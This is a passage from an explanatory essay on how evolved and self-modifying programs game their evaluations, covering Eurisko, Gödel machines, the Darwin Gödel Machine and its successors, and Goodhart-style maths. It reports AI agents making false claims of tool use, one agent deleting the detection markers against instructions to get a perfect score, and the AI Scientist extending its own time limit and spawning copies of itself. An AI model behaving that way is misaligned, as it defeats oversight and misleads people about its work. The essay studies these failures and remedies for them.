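The percentages are an impression, not a measurement. Lenat reports no run without his daily weeding, so we can't tell how far Eurisko could have got alone. He was in effect part of its evaluator, so a rule's survival depended partly on whether he liked it.

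In mathematics, Eurisko examined about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, first by its own measure and then on human inspection, and 11 of these were valuable new rules. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, the two fields it was exploring. Lenat suggests that great mathematicians had left little to find in these fields, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

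### Why small changes to code made sense

Lenat also came to think that AM's success had depended heavily on the language he wrote it in. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that every member was a set too. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, another sensible concept. Lenat writes that this makes it seem "much more like a fluke that AM worked". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kind of change stopped producing useful ideas.

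Lenat's first attempts to evolve rules failed because many of the rules had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years, he and later Eurisko itself divided these into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Changes to the code then often made sense again.

Lenat and Brown develop this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and emphasise representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge. If they are right, some of Eurisko's ability to improve its rules came from the people who had divided the rules up so that small changes would usually be meaningful. The explanation is candid and fits the history, but Lenat built both programs, so it does not independently confirm what the programs did.

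### Missing code and a late recovery

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised research based on impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was not always clear. Their example was AM, Eurisko's predecessor, whose techniques they called "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The objection applies even more strongly to Eurisko, because outsiders had less access to it, while Lenat's thesis told readers where AM was stored on a university computer and which four files to take if they wanted to steal it.

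Eurisko's code stayed private for about four decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the Lisp programmer White_Flame describes searching for AM's file names in November 2023 and finding Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a public archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory. They included AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. The files had been behind a password until Lenat's death, and he had told people who asked that he had kept no copies.

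The report of the recovery is well supported. White_Flame published both programs on GitHub, the older one as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, so anyone can compare the files with the archive. A user called seveno4 also ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system it was written for. *EURISKO lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum, repeats the news but adds no independent test.

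Eurisko existed and still runs, but this does not confirm what Lenat says it achieved. White_Flame does not report rerunning the fleet searches or finding H59. Lenat ran those searches on Xerox machines, and the recovered files come from Stanford, so they may not include the rules Eurisko had built up by the time of the tournaments. Even if the files were complete, a rerun would lack Lenat's hundred or so rounds of weeding.

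Some retellings go beyond the 1983 paper. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write in an entry on the forum LessWrong that the rule changes came one week before the 1982 tournament, and that the organisers later threatened to cancel the event if Lenat entered again. The paper mentions neither. Lenat finished revising it in October 1982, when he was still looking forward to the 1983 rules, so any such threat probably came later.

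The strength of the 1981 fleet is easier to check than its origin. According to Lenat, a Traveller magazine published the complete design that year, so anyone with the rulebooks could test it in battle against 20 large ships, but the test would not show how much of the design came from Eurisko. The main evidence for H59 is one paragraph in Lenat's paper, which gives the rule's worth and explains its trick but does not print its code. The trick is plausible in a program that let rules edit its records, and Lenat had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing bug. The recovered files could be better evidence if they contain a copy of the rule.

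## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code

Eurisko kept new rules that seemed useful, and Lenat deleted the harmful ones. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would not need this correction because it would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version was out of reach until capable language model agents arrived. The systems built from those agents do not require a proof. The best known, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests each change instead. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI published it in 2025.

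### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program is better than not running it. "Better" means higher utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

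where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the last step. The machine runs the rewrite only once it has proved that

u(switch to the new program) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching).

The right-hand side includes anything better that the machine might find by searching longer. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one, provided the axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test globally optimal.

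A rewrite may replace nearly all of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility formula. But the machine must first prove that switching to a new formula raises utility under the old one, so it can't adopt a formula just because it assigns enormous rewards. This requirement doesn't protect against a loophole in the original formula. Suppose an engineer rewards a factory controller for a low number of reported faults. If the controller could prove that ignoring the fault sensor lowers that number, it could rewrite itself to ignore the sensor.

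The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and the ways the environment can respond. Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes if the machine will run for a long time. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites have no proof and the machine would ignore them. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, since people cannot prove those rewrites useful either.

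A modern coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that tells the model what to do. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests to such an agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive a large neural network's reaction to a new tool from axioms, but the effect can be measured by adding the tool and counting how many tasks the agent solves.

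### An archive of agents

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other displayed whole files and overwrote them. The search then repeated these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Give a record of the parent's failed attempt at a task to a second language model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
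3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on benchmark tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that is scored also edits its own code next, so a better editing tool can help it both solve tasks and rewrite itself. AlphaEvolve instead uses a fixed system to edit separate programs.

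The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has rarely tried. With an invented archive of three agents, the chances would be:

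| Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 84% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 8% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 8% |

Once the second agent has produced nine working children, it is hardly more likely to become a parent again than an agent that has no children and solves only 20% of the tasks. Keeping weaker agents helped in practice. Twice in the lineage of the best agent on one benchmark, a child scored lower than its parent, but later descendants outscored both.

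The agents rewrote their own code, which changed the tools and working habits that each parent used to carry out a request. These were only part of the method of improvement. The agents could not change the language models, the step that wrote the requests, the formula for choosing parents or the benchmark.

### Gains on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two benchmarks, producing 80 children on each. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that people had filtered to remove unsolvable problems, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on Polyglot.

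The Polyglot figures come from the tasks used to guide the search. On the full benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, so the smaller search set was probably not easier in general. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, and the agents may also have overfitted the smaller set. The SWE-bench result has no such check, because its final score includes tasks that were used to select agents. The first 60 of those tasks came from only two Python projects, Django and Sphinx.

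The agents improved through ordinary engineering changes to their code. New features let them view a file by line number and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. Some of the gain therefore came from more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run.

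In 2025, a score of 50% was comparable to that of the best open-source agent the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but it was not a record. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best agents had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure coding ability, after an audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some tests rejected correct solutions.

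### What self-editing contributed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one version the original agent made every edit, so the agents improved but the editor did not. Another had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
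|---|---|---|
| First agent, before the search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed editor, where the original agent made every edit, the method still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench. The full method, which let improved agents do the editing, gained 30. The share of children that could still edit code also suggests that the editors improved. It was 51.3% in the full method and 32.5% with the fixed editor.

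These comparisons have two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full method also cost more, at about $22,000 for a run of about two weeks on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for a run with a fixed editor or without an archive. Testing was probably the largest expense, since trying one agent on 60 tasks cost roughly $350 and about 41 of the 80 children worked well enough to test further.

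Always choosing the best agent imitates the method in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), a project from the same spring. That project's agent also started out overwriting whole files and soon wrote itself better editing tools. In the ninth round it added a tool that finds where a name occurs in a program by analysing the code's structure. The paper suggests that the tool may have taken advantage of most of the benchmark tasks being in Python.

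Zhang and colleagues looked for such dependence by testing their best agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
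| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench kept much of its advantage when run with other models. The one evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained little over the first agent when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Many of the changes to its code may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini. Switching the unmodified first agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as effective as the search. It solved 32.0% of Polyglot with that model, slightly more than the 30.7% that the evolved agent solved with o3-mini.

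The search was also open to gaming, because the model that proposed improvements for SWE-bench received the benchmark's hidden tests along with the record of the failed attempt. It could have proposed code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and the agents' code and found no sign of this. The gains on tasks from the other benchmark support their finding, because memorised SWE-bench answers would not have helped there.

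### A perfect score without the markers

The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change so people could trace it. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score by circumventing the measurement.

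In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the search to find agents that made false claims of tool use less often. When a task grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run.

To detect the false claims, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text indicated a fake call. The researchers tested each agent on three tasks, each worth up to two points. An agent earned the first point for having no detected fakes and could earn the second only if the model also used a tool every time it was called. The final score was the average of the three task scores.

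In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67, the score that two perfect tasks and one half-perfect task would give. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, one of which deleted a false claim from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this agent as a partial but honest solution, though deleting a false claim doesn't prevent the model from making it.

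Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model might still make false claims, but the detector could no longer find them. The scoring code was unchanged, and the researchers had hidden it from the agents during editing. Agents gamed the score more often when that code was visible, so hiding it helped but did not prevent gaming.

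Zhang and colleagues report the gaming and print the edit that caused it, but they don't explain how they noticed it. A perfect score after two edits would have been a good reason to look, and the archive made it easy to compare the agent's code with its parent's. But the edit is easy to misread, because a comment in the new code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers, which sounds like routine tidying.

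The evaluator depended on markers that came from the agent's own code, so the agent could remove them. The program that deleted the files of correct answers also changed something its evaluator depended on. If the isolated environment had recorded which commands actually ran, removing the markers would not have hidden a fake call. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring the use of a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest, much like Eurisko's protected core.

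An earlier project had the same weakness. In 2024 Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, in which language models propose experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper about the results. Three of the people who built it, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. When some of the AI Scientist's experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, a script kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened.

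When the system edited the time limit, it was changing an experiment's script, which was its normal job. It did not change its language models or its general procedure, though people sometimes cite the edit as an AI system rewriting itself. A separate program that stops an experiment after a fixed time would enforce the limit whatever the script contained.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

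The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks will also make better changes to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is not always true. Their group, which includes Schmidhuber, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its three children solve 30%, 35% and 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its children solve 45%, 50% and 55%. A scores higher, but its children average 35% and B's average 50%, so B's line looks more promising. The value of a line depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from those it has tested.

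According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, the system chooses between lines by Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible value for each line based on the line's results so far, then picks the line with the highest value. A line with few results has a wide range of plausible values, so it sometimes gets the highest one and is tested again.

The paper also connects this measure with the original Gödel machine through a theorem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the theorem as saying that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the measure's true value for every agent could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has only estimates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular rewrite will help.

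Wang and colleagues evolved an agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, then tested it on another subset, SWE-bench Lite, with the larger GPT-5. The agent matched the best officially verified results of human-designed agents. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains that the team chose its measure because a high test score often fails to predict whether an agent can keep improving over several generations.

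### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step decides what to ask the agent to change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. Each hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies both parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an earlier attempt at this idea, Gödel Agent, which replaces pieces of its own code while running.

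In one run, the hyperagents had to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and also design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The best agents predicted 71% of the decisions correctly on held-out papers, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent designed by people. The first agent scored zero, but that is a misleading baseline because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Accepting every paper would probably have been right about half the time, since one later version accepted 94% of papers and was right 52% of the time.

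On the robot task, the hyperagents were first trained on walking and then had to design a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. They scored 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that measured the height of the torso. Their rewards almost always led the robot to jump. The rewards from a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these domains often led the robot to stand tall instead, like the motionless towers among Krcah's jumping creatures. However, the hyperagents' advantage over the adapted version was not statistically significant on either task.

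The agents also improved their editing procedure by recording scores over time and keeping notes on what had worked. One agent noted that the latest change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and the next edit added clearer grounds for rejection.

To see whether such habits helped elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues gave evolved agents a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems, and allowed 50 rounds of edits. They kept the editing part fixed so that only the task-solving part could improve.

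| What the researchers transferred | Median accuracy gained after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Evolved task-solving part only | 10 points |
| Evolved editing part only | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

This is good evidence that the agents had acquired a more effective way of making changes, although the starting score was again zero and the first agent had again failed to produce the right format. The advantage was smaller in a longer run of 200 rounds, in which the editing part could also keep changing. The transferred agents reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

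The language model, the tasks, the choice of parents and the scoring all stayed fixed in the main experiments. The paper treats this as a limit on self-modification but also as a benefit to stability and safety. A hyperagent that could edit its own scoring could get a high score more easily by doing so than by solving the tasks. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could still game the training tasks, even with fixed scoring and test tasks it could not see.

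### Changes that a benchmark can miss

Some newer agents modify themselves while working, with no long search beforehand. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes new tools for itself when a task seems to need them. The agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On 60 of the problems, it beat the best of three earlier self-improving agents by 8.3 percentage points, or five problems. The earlier agents had needed more than 500 hours of preparation.

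This saves a great deal of computing time, but a tool written in the middle of a task goes into use without the benchmark tests that each child of the Darwin Gödel Machine received. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools, and that an agent's safety training could lose its effect as the agent accumulated memories of past work. These problems affected even agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time.

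The memory problem can arise without any change to the agent's code. Suppose an agent that reviews expense claims keeps notes on which decisions staff rated highly. If staff always rated quick approvals highly, the notes would increasingly support approval, and the agent might start to approve claims it should have questioned. Comparing two versions of the program would not reveal the cause. A benchmark that counts completed tasks would not reveal the problem either, because an agent that approves every claim still completes every task.

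## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The agent that removed its own markers and the circuits that amplified radio signals were very different systems, but both scored well without doing the intended task. The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Score | Aim | What it exploited | Changed itself? | How people found out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-timing classifier | Correct labels | Recognise cats | Data: position of the files | No | Unknown | Weak: one second-hand comment |
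| Thompson's tone discriminator | Voltage difference between two tones | Tell the tones apart | Surroundings: its block of cells and the temperature | No | Tests in other cells and temperatures | Strong: two detailed papers |
| Layzell's "radio" circuits | Strength and frequency of the output | An oscillator | Surroundings: stray signals | No | Oscilloscope | Good, but the source of the signals is an inference |
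| Sims's creatures | Speed | Walking and swimming | Simulator errors, and a score that rewarded falling | No | Visible in the animations | Good: his 1994 paper gives the remedies |
| Q\*bert network | Game points | Play well | Simulator: a bug in the game | No | Scores and videos | Strong: public code, repeated on a console |
| GenProg's patches | Tests passed | Working programs | Scoring code and missing tests | No | Outsiders reran and read the patches | Strong: a check of every patch |
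| Sakana AI's kernels | Speed, after a correctness check | Fast, correct kernels | Scoring code | No | Outside users ran them | Good: the company confirmed it |
| Avida organisms that stopped in the test | Copying rate in a separate test | No gain in copying speed | Data: the test's fixed inputs | Only through copying errors | Copying rates rose | Fair: the experimenter's account, without code |
| Tierra's parasites | None | Structures nobody had designed | Surroundings: neighbours' code | Only through copying errors | Ray studied the programs | Strong: a detailed paper |
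| Eurisko's rule H59 | Credit for useful conjectures | Rules that discover things | Credit records | Yes | Lenat traced its high worth | Fair: one paragraph by Lenat |
| Darwin Gödel Machine agent | Few detected false claims of tool use | Few false claims | Instruments: markers in its own code | Yes | Not explained | Good: the published edit |

Apart from Tierra, every case involved a measurement that stood in for what people wanted, and the trouble usually came from something they had taken for granted. Ofria assumed that an organism would behave the same way in the test as outside it. Layzell guarded against mains hum but not against other stray signals. Thompson's discriminator worked, and its limits appeared only when he changed the conditions.

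Whether a program could modify itself mattered less than what it could read or write. H59 and the agent that removed its markers belonged to self-modifying systems, and both tampered with something the evaluator relied on. But an ordinary evolved program did the same when it deleted the files of correct answers, because it could write to the disk. The disk timer, if it existed, and the Avida organisms only had to read something that revealed the answer. Removing write access prevents tampering but doesn't stop programs from using leaked information.

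### Why harder search can widen the gap

Suppose that each candidate's score is its merit plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. If a search draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages

√2 × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected largest of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand.

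| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Merit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, because a high score is as likely to come from error as from true quality. An engineer who tries 1,000 candidates instead of ten gets a better one but overestimates it by twice as much.

More of the search is wasted when the test is less accurate. Merit's share of the winning score is the variance of merit divided by the sum of the variances of merit and error. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of merit, this share is a tenth. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates then scores about 10 standard deviations of merit above average, but its actual merit is only about 1 above average.

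In both examples merit keeps rising as the search grows, because a bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that merit can stop rising when large errors are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They were studying the scores that developers use to train language models, but the theorem covers any score that is the sum of merit and an independent error. Instead of keeping the best of N candidates, they accept every candidate whose score reaches a threshold *t*, and then raise *t* without limit. The expected merit of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, selected or not, if

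- merit has a finite average;
- errors are "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them alone almost always accounts for it;
- huge merit is sufficiently rarer than huge error, so that for some p > 1 the ratio t^p × P(merit > t) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected merit can rise without limit. This happens when merit has no upper limit and P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, which is true of a bell curve.

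A single bug can temporarily cause the same failure. Suppose merit follows the same bell curve as before and the evaluator measures it perfectly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's expected merit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |

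The engineer would do better to stop at 100 candidates than to go on to 3,000. In a much larger search, the winner's merit would slowly recover, because many candidates would trigger the bug and the best of them would win. It would stay low only if the search kept finding larger and larger errors in the score. That is conceivable when the score is the speed of a simulated creature or a kernel, which has no obvious ceiling, but not when it is the share of tests passed, which can't exceed 100%.

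Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this kind of collapse, though a bound can also do harm. If developers capped a stock-trading program's reward, for example, the program would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Both theorems assume that a candidate's error is independent of its merit, but in several of the cases it isn't. A kernel that computes nothing, for example, is also the quickest to finish. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this dependence stops merit from rising even though large errors are rare. Merit follows the standard bell curve. The evaluator measures candidates exactly if their merit is above 1 or below −1, but adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2 for the mediocre ones in between. To score 10, an outstanding candidate needs a merit of 10, which has a chance of less than one in 10²³. A mediocre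 candidate needs an error of at least 9, which has a chance of about three in a million. Almost all the very high scores therefore belong to mediocre candidates, so the expected merit of high scorers can't keep rising. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, the average, but it should be 1. Candidates with a merit just below 1 need the smallest errors, and the higher the threshold, the more they outnumber the other mediocre candidates that pass it.

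They suspect that this kind of dependence affects real training. The scores they sampled from a model that rates a chatbot's answers looked roughly like a bell curve, which by itself should have been harmless. But Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that pushing such scores too high made the answers worse.

Errors also do more harm in evolutionary search than in random drawing, because evolutionary search breeds from the candidates that scored well. An error that helped a parent therefore usually helps its offspring too.

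### What the anecdotes can establish

Several of the cases rest partly or wholly on the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the accounts come from people who were there. The organisers sorted them into four classes:

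- misspecified fitness functions, where the researchers had asked for something other than what they meant;
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploited a bug nobody knew about;
- exceeded expectations, where it found a legitimate solution that the researchers had not thought of or had thought impossible;
- convergence with biology, where the result resembled something in nature.

The classes overlap. The program that deleted the answer files is in the first class, but it would also fit the second, because it succeeded as a result of how the scoring code treated a missing file.

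The collection can't provide a failure rate, because a call for anecdotes doesn't reveal how many experiments could have gone wrong but didn't. The 90 submissions might represent 1,000 experiments or 100,000. The organisers accepted about a third of the submissions, which reflects their taste rather than how evolution behaves.

The selection of cases favours good stories. Researchers remember the funny ones, co-authorship gave them a reason to send those in, and the organisers picked the best. Detection has a similar bias. People look hardest at results that seem too good, so they are more likely to notice a shortcut that scores a million points than one that raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, which looks like ordinary progress.

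Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, so faults fixed along the way go unrecorded. They conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. This may well be true, and the range of systems in their collection gives it some support, but we can't tell from it how common they are. They suggest surveying researchers, which would still depend on memory but would at least include researchers with no surprises to report.

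The few counts available differ widely. Qi and colleagues judged all but five of GenProg's 414 reported patches wrong, while in the IBM experiment the share of winning programs that exploited the scorer ranged from zero to 18%, depending on the task. These figures describe particular evaluators, so averaging them wouldn't give a rate for evolutionary search.

A reliable anecdote can still establish that a certain fault is possible in a certain set-up. The accounts listed in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* vary widely in reliability. They include experiments with published code and video, but also three stories that the programmer Alex Irpan heard from other researchers. In one of these, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table. It hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target, which was defined relative to the table, landed near the end of the arm. Irpan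 finds the stories plausible but says that they are second-hand and that he has seen no video.

### Surprises that helped

Failures make up less than half of the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Of its 27 headings, 11 are in the first two classes, which contain the failures, and 16 are in the other two.

Some surprises gave researchers a better design than the one they had in mind. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each light sensor controls the wheel on the opposite side. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning in seemingly inefficient, uneven circles. Spinning still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots, and got stuck in corners less often. It was also easier for evolution to find, because many settings produce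 spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance.

In other cases, a surprising result exposed a fault, but the run still produced a working solution. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round.

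Whether an unintended solution is a helpful surprise or an exploit can depend on what the team wanted. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking if a leg broke. The search looked for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including no contact by any foot. The team thought this was impossible, but a robot evolved that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It qualified because the score left out the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait. The team was pleased because it wanted variety, but a team that wanted the robot to carry a camera on its back would have called the same gait a bug.

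### How the remedies compare

Varied conditions work best against accidental regularities. Shuffling the food items removed the pattern that the alternating networks had relied on, and scoring each circuit by its worst result on four chips helped Thompson and Layzell evolve one that tolerated temperature changes. Random test inputs helped less in Avida, where some fast organisms still passed. Varying the conditions does not expose a flaw that is present in all of them, such as a sorting test that accepts an empty list.

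**Held-out tests** correct for luck. If a score is merit plus independent error, the error on a second test averages zero, so the winner's score falls on average to its merit. Held-out tests can also show that an improvement extends beyond the cases used for selection. Zhang and colleagues ran one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Python tasks only, then tested the resulting agent on other programming languages. It did about as well on them as an agent from a search that had used all the languages. But a held-out test misses any error that recurs in the new cases, and it stops being held out once somebody uses its results to choose between candidates.

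Exact checking gives the firmest answers where it is possible, and it can clear a suspicious result as well as expose a false one. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a program for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to work. The researchers expected a bug in the scoring, so they tested the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

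Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all, and even a complete check covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met its formal specification and was twice as good as designs from an earlier study, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick.

**A protected evaluator** prevents tampering, which is why Lenat eventually resorted to one. Protection fails when the evaluator relies on information that the candidate supplies, as with the markers in the agent's code or the false prices in IBM's broadcasting task. It also doesn't correct the evaluator's own mistakes. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. No candidate altered their energy model, but the model was flawed, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the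 next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

**Inspection of winners** exposed more of the faults in the table than any other method, partly because nobody has to guess the fault in advance. However, the inspector must know what a good answer looks like. Marc Schoenauer's group evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and the maps scored very well on a standard measure. An expert rejected them at once because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks, which nobody experienced with seismic data would believe. Inspection misses faults that leave no visible trace, and it usually comes late in the search.

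Automating the inspection makes it possible to check every candidate, but a search can also exploit flaws in the automated check. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2017 project by Saunders and colleagues on the Atari game Road Runner. Learning programs tend to die at the right moment in this game so that they can replay a high-scoring level. The researchers trained a neural network to block moves that would lose a life. Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, and some remained because the learning program could stumble on ways of dying that looked unlike the network's training examples.

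## Whether the cases show that self-improving software is unpredictable

Writers on AI risk cite evolved circuits and similar cases as evidence that powerful software will be unpredictable. That can mean that

- the designers did not foresee a result;
- nobody could have foreseen it;
- nobody could have controlled it.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before, but none implies the next. For example, nobody can predict which balls a lottery machine will draw, but it can draw only the balls inside it, and it stops when someone switches it off.

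### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and uncontrollable

Nearly all the cases surprised their designers. Bird and Layzell, for instance, selected for an oscillating signal and naturally assumed that they would get an oscillator, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*.

The evidence that nobody could have foreseen the results is much weaker, because the same kinds of fault recur. An engineer who has read about Sims's creatures can predict that a search for speed will exploit energy errors in a simulator. Shuffling the examples is a routine precaution and would have stopped the alternating networks.

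Predicting the exact trick is much harder. Bird and Layzell compare their radio with the small bones of the mammalian ear, which evolved from jaw bones that had earlier been gill arches in fish. Someone could have foreseen that only by considering every possible use of every bone. Thompson's tone discriminator comes closest to an unforeseeable result, because its timing depends on a physical effect that he and Layzell could not identify even afterwards.

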